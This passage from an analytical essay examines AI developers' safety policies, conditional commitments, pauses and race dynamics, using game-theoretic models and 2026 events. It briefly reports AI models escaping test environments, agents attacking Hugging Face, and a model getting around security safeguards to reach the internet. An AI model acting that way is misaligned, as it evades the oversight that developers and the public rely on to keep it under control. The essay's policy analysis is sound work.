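Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February and gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. For biological weapons, models were too capable for Anthropic to argue that the risk was low, but the evidence was too weak to prove that it was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements for more advanced models. For example, according to the research organization RAND, nobody can yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

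Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contends that total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

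The models in earlier sections partly support this argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader's restraint can greatly increase the danger if two rivals are left to race each other. In Gan's model, a leader's restraint reduces the danger, though by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic's argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A company that stopped for years while it waited for better security might well lose its researchers and its influence, but it is less clear why stopping for a few weeks would have the same effect.

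Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly requirements or even a pause. Withholding the declaration could have misled the public about the risk.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger protection against theft by states into the industry recommendations. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy began with strict requirements for future models, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not have similar ones. Anthropic now begins with weaker requirements and will adopt stricter ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

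By the logic of the matching example, two companies with the old policy would both be careful from the start until one found evidence that the other wasn't, whereas two with the new policy could each wait indefinitely for evidence that the other was careful.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic kept some conditional promises. Appendix A of its new policy sets out three scenarios in which the company's conduct depends on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-level research teams.

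| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | What would prevent it from applying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | A competitor is close behind |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | To meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and to delay if necessary | One of those competitors is careless or secretive |
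| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | The safeguard would cost Anthropic more |

Anthropic's promise for the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures is the closest to a matching promise. In it, Anthropic assures a careful rival that it will not take advantage of the rival's caution. But the rival can't bring the promise into effect by itself, because every other competitor with such a model also has to qualify. If there are three competitors and each has an independent 70% chance of convincing Anthropic that it qualifies, the promise has only a 34% chance of applying.

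Anthropic made no specific promise for a close race in which at least one competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A competitor could end Anthropic's obligation as leader by catching up, and prevent the matching promise from taking effect by keeping its safety work secret.

Anthropic acknowledged these limits in the appendix, writing that it would often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applied and would have to use its judgment. It still thought such commitments could help prevent an accidental race if other developers also showed clearly that they were being careful. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development in any circumstances, which permits restraint but doesn't assure rivals that it will pause.

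Schelling's tests of credibility suggest that even the firmest of these promises is fairly weak. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals may get no warning. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

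### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on Anthropic's old commitments and that abandoning them will make cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments. The old commitments allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a careless rival had reached a danger threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz argues that this exception did not cover the change, because Anthropic may now be the first to reach one.

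Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic's employees told people. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had dismissed a critic by saying the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clear limits, not that those limits would never change.

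Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have followed the old policy regardless of the consequences. Habryka called it unworkable and agreed that the company was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change before it had to break the commitment in practice.

Sam Bowman, another researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be. He said the new commitments still had some force, particularly because outsiders could check more of what the company disclosed about risks and safeguards. Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it will grade itself against.

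Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down the risk it was adding. They were less worried than others about losing the promise, since they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

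Williams and Freund object that an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to act, while a report that discloses a high risk but still justifies a release would attract less attention. They add that other companies might weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval before it releases very capable models.

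Withdrawing a promise that a company would not keep can make its remaining promises easier to believe, because the withdrawn promise gave rivals false information. But Anthropic's withdrawal also showed that a company could abandon a prominent safety commitment and suffer mainly criticism. If this lowered a rival's estimate of the chance that Anthropic will keep its word from 50% to 30%, a matching promise would no longer give that rival a reason to hold back in the prisoner's dilemma, because the estimate would fall below the required 1/3.

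### A threshold that experts can't agree on

In November 2026, Anthropic's policy faced a test of whether anyone could tell when one of its conditions had been met. The policy has a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research, which Anthropic counts as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company sees AI capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic intends this threshold to reflect its definition of a highly capable model.

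On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's expected rate of progress.

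Outside experts with access to private data were also unsure whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold at that time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded from the public evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

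Rivals have even less information than METR. Anthropic removed some of its forecasts from the public record and said its redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. A company that wants to keep its lead therefore has a reason to hide the evidence rivals would need to check its promises.

Under Appendix A, the November declaration would have obliged Anthropic to delay only if there was also clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors had good safeguards. The declaration gives some support to the argument that companies are more candid when candor does them less harm. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold before it was clear that its existing models had, and it might not have done so if the announcement had automatically triggered a pause.

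According to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's voluntary steps as a show of support for the legislation he was proposing. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said he hoped to formalize the steps over time.

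Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A rival can't observe what the company believes, so it can't plan around that promise.

Mowshowitz said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The November delay was to last at least six weeks. Whether that counts depends on what he meant by "extended", much as Anthropic's obligations depend on what it means by "soon" and "significant lead".

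### What OpenAI and Google do if a rival is careless

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. It first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

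Google DeepMind left itself more freedom. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations in the field adopt similar ones. It did not commit to staying ahead of a careless rival.

These clauses resemble the threat in a matching promise, since one company's carelessness may lead another to take less care. But they are weak threats, because a rival that released a dangerous system would already have its lead in the market, and OpenAI could respond only in ways that added little to the overall risk. The clauses mainly limit what a company loses by being careful when others are not.

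OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than its rival prevents one kind of downward spiral. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 40. OpenAI could go down to 41. If the rival had made the same promise, it could not then use OpenAI's reduction as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI would still be the safer of the two. But if a third company released a comparable system with safeguards at 10, both could go down to 11, provided each judged the added risk to be small.

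## Does a developer's costly example change what rivals do?

A developer can also pay for a precaution before rivals have promised to do the same, and hope that they follow. This hope is part of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei writes that the company was founded on the idea that a careful developer could reduce the risk from rivals' models as well as its own. He calls the process a "Race to the Top".

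He means that a company can show responsible practices are possible, and that competition for staff and customers will then push other companies to adopt them. He does not mean that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

### Recruits, methods and risk reports

Amodei describes the influence of recruits in the most detail. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts a job for this reason, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

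Amodei does not name the companies or the practices, so outsiders can't check his claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise it.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows roughly how strong this pull has to be. Suppose that when only one developer is careful, researchers worth *t* leave the careless developer for the careful one. The careless developer then gets 5 − *t* instead of 5, and the careful one gets *t* instead of 0. The payoffs are still 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both are careless.

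| Value of the researchers who move (*t*) | Best response to a careful rival | Best response to a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Careless | Careless |
| Between 1 and 2 | Careless | Careful |
| Above 2 | Careful | Careful |

Above 2, both developers will be careful. Between 1 and 2, a developer gains by being careful alone, but its rival then does best by staying careless, as in a game of chicken. Recruits can reward only the precautions they can see, and they have no better employer to choose if all are equally careless.

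Companies can also copy safety methods that a competitor has published, which lowers their safety tax. Publishing can therefore work even on a rival that doesn't care about its reputation. It helps less with precautions that consist mainly of waiting.

Amodei also expects detailed public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of AI. Regulators can bind companies that would ignore an example, but they may start with the company that raised the alarm. In June 2026, Amodei asked the US government to block dangerous AI. Days later, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, and then restricted OpenAI's too. Amodei's request may have had little to do with these actions. Reports that suspected Chinese hackers had got into Anthropic's Mythos model had worried officials,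 according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026).

### A race in capability and a race in safety

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension over six years, but its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote, he adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still start a race to the top, though a less powerful one.

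Mowshowitz uses these admissions to argue that Anthropic, by racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), leads others to race toward it too, while its safety practices lead them toward a "top" that is far too low. He also asks why Anthropic needs the lead at all if it can set an example from second place. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that some safety researchers who have broken with the company similarly argue that it has pushed the industry closer to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

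Both sides accept that the two races exist, so they disagree mainly about how large each one is. Suppose Anthropic's example reduces the total hazard by 20%, but its competition speeds up the other race and raises the hazard by 30%. The hazard is then 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04 times what it would have been without Anthropic. The example would have to reduce the hazard by about 23% to offset that increase.

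Mowshowitz's complaint about the low "top" amounts to a limit on the first number. If Anthropic's practices remove only 20% of the hazard, then a faster race that adds more than 25% will leave the hazard higher than before, even if rivals copy all of those practices. His point about second place is that a weaker example could do more good overall. A company slightly behind the leader might reduce the hazard by only 12% but add only 10%, leaving the hazard about 3% lower than it would be without the company.

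These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Amodei claims that the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist, but nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The cases below can show only whether rivals changed their behavior and whether they had other reasons to.

### Safety frameworks after 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is the example that spread furthest. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had done so by February 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a draft.

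The policy required little of Anthropic at first, because its models were well below the thresholds for expensive safeguards. Anthropic and at least one rival later accepted that expense, so companies changed their conduct as well as their written policies. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against misuse for biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July.

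Governments and outside experts also encouraged developers to adopt policies of this kind. METR, then called ARC Evals, had promoted them to the whole industry. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and developers also made the Seoul promises to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic may have strengthened their biological safeguards within two months of each other simply because their models had become dangerous at about the same time.

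These other causes weaken the evidence that Anthropic's example mattered. Suppose that government pressure alone would have given the frameworks a 60% chance of spreading, and that pressure combined with Anthropic's example gave them an 80% chance. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the example mattered should raise that only to 57% after seeing the frameworks spread. If they had not spread, the observer should have lowered it to 33%.

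The example may also have influenced rivals slowly, through the law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Legislators could more easily require this because most of those companies had already done it.

Companies may have copied the exceptions too. Anthropic's clause about careless rivals dates from October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both had similar clauses by April 2025. If competition spread the promise, it probably helped spread these exceptions as well.

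### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US Defense Department using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

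Its rivals took the business. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the department use its models for any lawful government purpose.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company shared both of Anthropic's limits, that its agreement with the department reflected them, and that the department should offer the same terms to every AI company. Critics replied that a contract allowing all lawful uses made those limits depend on how the government interpreted the law. A few days later, OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

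The added wording is the best evidence that Anthropic's stand influenced a rival. Customers and OpenAI's staff could compare the two companies directly, and Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. This is roughly how Amodei says a race to the top should work. But Anthropic's stand changed the terms of OpenAI's sale without preventing it. A buyer that can turn to another supplier loses little when one company refuses, and each rival knows that if it also refuses, another company may get the contract.

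### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave selected partners access so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model and promised up to $100 million in free use.

OpenAI seemed to follow a week later. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, only to security professionals it had vetted. But OpenAI had started its vetting program in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and both companies faced the same problem of models that could help attackers as well as defenders. Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ordinary paying customers. Britain's AI Security Institute found that model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

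So OpenAI limited access to a specialized product but, unlike Anthropic, did not keep its strongest general model off the market. It relied instead on safeguards built into GPT-5.5. OpenAI could reasonably call that a different judgment about how to make a release safe, and Anthropic soon moved in the same direction, releasing Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. According to *'I was clearly wrong'*, Anthropic then withdrew both models worldwide because of US export controls and restored access after the Commerce Department lifted them. That second restriction was not voluntary, so it is not evidence of whether one developer's example influences its rivals.

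Anthropic does not seem to have lost its lead by holding Mythos back. Elon Musk had said in September 2025 that Anthropic could never win. In July 2026, he wrote that he had been "clearly wrong" and that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Rivals could conclude that a short restriction may do a company little enough harm that they could copy it. They could also conclude that a company's small sacrifice is little evidence that it would make a large one.

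### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI was the next to set an example. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and moved resources to safety work at the same time. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example.

The escape influenced Anthropic more than the pause did. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei called for a slowdown in September because AI had begun to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

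A security incident at one company can make several others more careful, because each learns something about its own systems. If they slow down one after another, observers could mistake this for imitation.

### The September essay and the embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked all AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026), whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could examine how Anthropic trained its models as well as the finished products, according to Parekh. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though Anthropic could remove confidential material.

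Other companies agreed unusually quickly. Parekh writes that by that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed the call to slow down, and the head of Microsoft had also agreed. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that a faster race requires. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, a 2026 report carried by ABC News, says in its headline that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

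Even the rivals' statements can't be credited entirely to the essay. The day before it appeared, Siddiqui reported that Altman had already discussed a joint voluntary pause with his employees. Former researchers had been issuing warnings, staff had resigned, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had worked together to escape from test environments. The employees' petition from July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually gathered 1,386 signatures.

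A chief executive who says that everyone should slow down also gives up nothing until the others do. Rivals who endorsed Amodei's essay showed that they would accept, or at least not openly oppose, a common rule, but they did not commit to slowing down alone.

Anthropic did its own part. By 15 October, it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be independent and should not, for example, own shares in the company they assess. It took on the burden of admitting outsiders to work it normally keeps secret.

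Soon after the essay, rivals made a related promise when they signed a White House accord and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his. His offer may have helped to shape it, but the government was also asking for such commitments. Some rivals had already been willing to admit outsiders before the essay, as Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they took part in METR's pilot study early in the year.

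METR's first results also showed a conflict between openness and competition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was again that the information could help rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Rivals could therefore learn how the evaluators judged Anthropic, but could not check much of their reasoning.

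Amodei compared the evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks the evaluators' arrangement is weaker. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

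Evaluators could also influence companies without penalties. If recruits and customers trust METR's judgment, a company could lose staff and sales after an unfavorable report. That would put pressure on rivals only if they also let evaluators in, and the most careless company has the strongest reason to refuse.

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models later in September. An internal OpenAI model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI had also paused in August, before the essay, after a similar failure. The security failure is enough to explain the second pause even if Amodei didn't persuade OpenAI, though Altman's public support for slowing down may have made the pause easier to announce.

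OpenAI's decision on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to attribute to an emergency. The company cancelled the planned October launch because the model fell short of its own safety standard. Two weeks earlier, Altman had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, so releasing a model that failed OpenAI's own tests would have been embarrassing. Another company's essay could plausibly have influenced the decision in this way, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

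Anthropic did not respond with similar restraint at the time. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved its model. Sonnet was a cheaper model with added protection against hacking, so the release did not necessarily breach the slower pace Amodei had asked for. But it gave customers something new to buy from Anthropic after OpenAI had postponed its launch.

OpenAI argued in November that the industry needed shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). It did not conclude that other developers would follow its example.

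### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

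Besides giving up time on one training run, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.

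Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a delay that set it back the full six weeks would halve its lead.

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan used for his model, estimates a much smaller effect on the danger. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the project's median estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models can go on improving the methods that the next model will use.

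The 14-day wait could achieve more, because it would apply again to each new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock made a separate estimate with the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might improve itself. They also considered the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Step | What it postpones | Estimated postponement |
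|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

The figures for the waits assume that developers continue them throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Even a 60-day wait gains only about four months, because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of estimates come from the same forecasting group's work, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

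Rivals further limit how long Anthropic can postpone the first dangerous system by waiting. If the nearest rival is ten days behind Anthropic and carries on as before, the delay can be at most ten days.

Lifland's estimate also gives some reason to doubt how much Anthropic sacrificed. By that estimate, the delay shortens the company's lead in the race to the most powerful systems by only a few days. Anthropic could still lose more in the market, where customers compare the models they can buy today.

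Critics who want a much larger slowdown were unimpressed. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says his figure of 50 should have been 85. Lifland was more positive, calling the essay a step in the right direction and seeing value in practicing a waiting period. But he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. In his view, an example has to be large to persuade a rival government.

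Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters figures of about 8% and a price of $98.85 in early trading. The week before the announcement, the shares had been below their offering price of $83. They had begun trading only 11 days before it, after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

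The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to seriously harm the company, but it does not show that they rewarded caution. The share price of a newly listed company moves a lot in any case, and investors learned other things from the same essay, including that Anthropic was pressing for rules that would slow its competitors too. Rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend, and some buyers may have been reacting to those.

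OpenAI responded the same day with a written proposal. Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and on the safeguards required before each further step. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

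Altman and Brockman were probably not reacting to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the main idea the week before, and Altman had called for shared standards at the United Nations in September. Google DeepMind seemed to be speeding up. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's announcement the company had credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving AI. By 5 December, rivals had had less than a week to respond, too little time to judge whether any will change their training plans.

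Anthropic may have followed OpenAI's example. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused twice and shelved a model, while Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for safety, had kept going. In a race to the top, that difference should have put pressure on Anthropic, and in November it announced a delay that no incident had forced. The delay is therefore a more plausible case of imitation than either of OpenAI's pauses.

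But Anthropic had other reasons for the delay. Earlier in November, it had told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that days earlier a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI company. Anthropic had also just completed its share sale, so a delay could no longer reduce the amount it raised. OpenAI, which has been preparing its own share sale, has now seen Anthropic's share price rise after Anthropic announced a delay.

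## Would sharing the winnings reduce the pressure to race?

A developer that holds back, whether it made a promise or is following another company's example, risks coming second. A developer that delayed by a month could lose its whole reward if the winner took everything, but would lose only the month if every developer received the same amount whoever finished first. Several proposals therefore try to narrow the gap between the rewards for winning and losing.

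### A smaller prize

In Gan's main example, the prize for commercial leadership makes up half of everything the three developers stand to gain. If the winner has to put half of the prize into a pool that all three divide equally, the contested part falls from half to a quarter of the total. A developer's hurdle, the cut in hazard it requires before it accepts another month of delay, drops from 8.3% to 4.5%.

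| Change | Share of computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contested prize cut from 0.50 to 0.25 of the total | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers instead of three | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

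Sharing the whole prize equally would have the same effect as awarding it without regard to speed. Sharing the first half of the prize therefore lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, and sharing the rest lowers it by another 37 points. A risk of 12% remains, twice the risk under a common rule, because each developer still bears only a third of the danger it adds.

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Ending the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers first had to count all the hazard from their own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and ending the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates gives three times as much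 weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous, so people who think the danger is moderate should expect less from sharing the prize. When racing carries a 25% risk, ending the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%.

### Releasing a system at an expected loss

The size of the prize may also determine whether anyone releases an AI system too risky to be worth releasing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states that can each deploy a very powerful AI. Whoever deploys first bears the cost, and a disaster harms both equally.

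Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 100. Tan's formulas then give two thresholds for the value of a safe AI:

| Share that goes to the side that comes second | Going first beats coming second above | Going first is worth more than nothing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | Never | 75 |

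If the winner takes everything and a safe AI is worth 30, each side would rather go first than second, even though it expects to lose by deploying. The size of the disaster doesn't affect this choice, because the side that comes second suffers it too. Giving second place a 40% share removes the problem. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, second place would need about 49%.

This result relies on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy an equally risky system. If waiting made it less likely that anyone would deploy one, a bigger potential disaster would be a reason to wait.

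Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with verification. When monitoring shows that a rival is years away, the leader has less need to rush. But a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. It has less reason to do so if it will get a share of the winnings anyway.

But under an equal split, the side that goes first bears the 10 alone, so each would prefer the other to go first, even if the AI were perfectly safe.

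### The windfall clause

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is the *windfall clause*, a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a schedule that works like income tax, with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
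|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next profits up to $2.68 trillion, and 20% on the rest. That comes to $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

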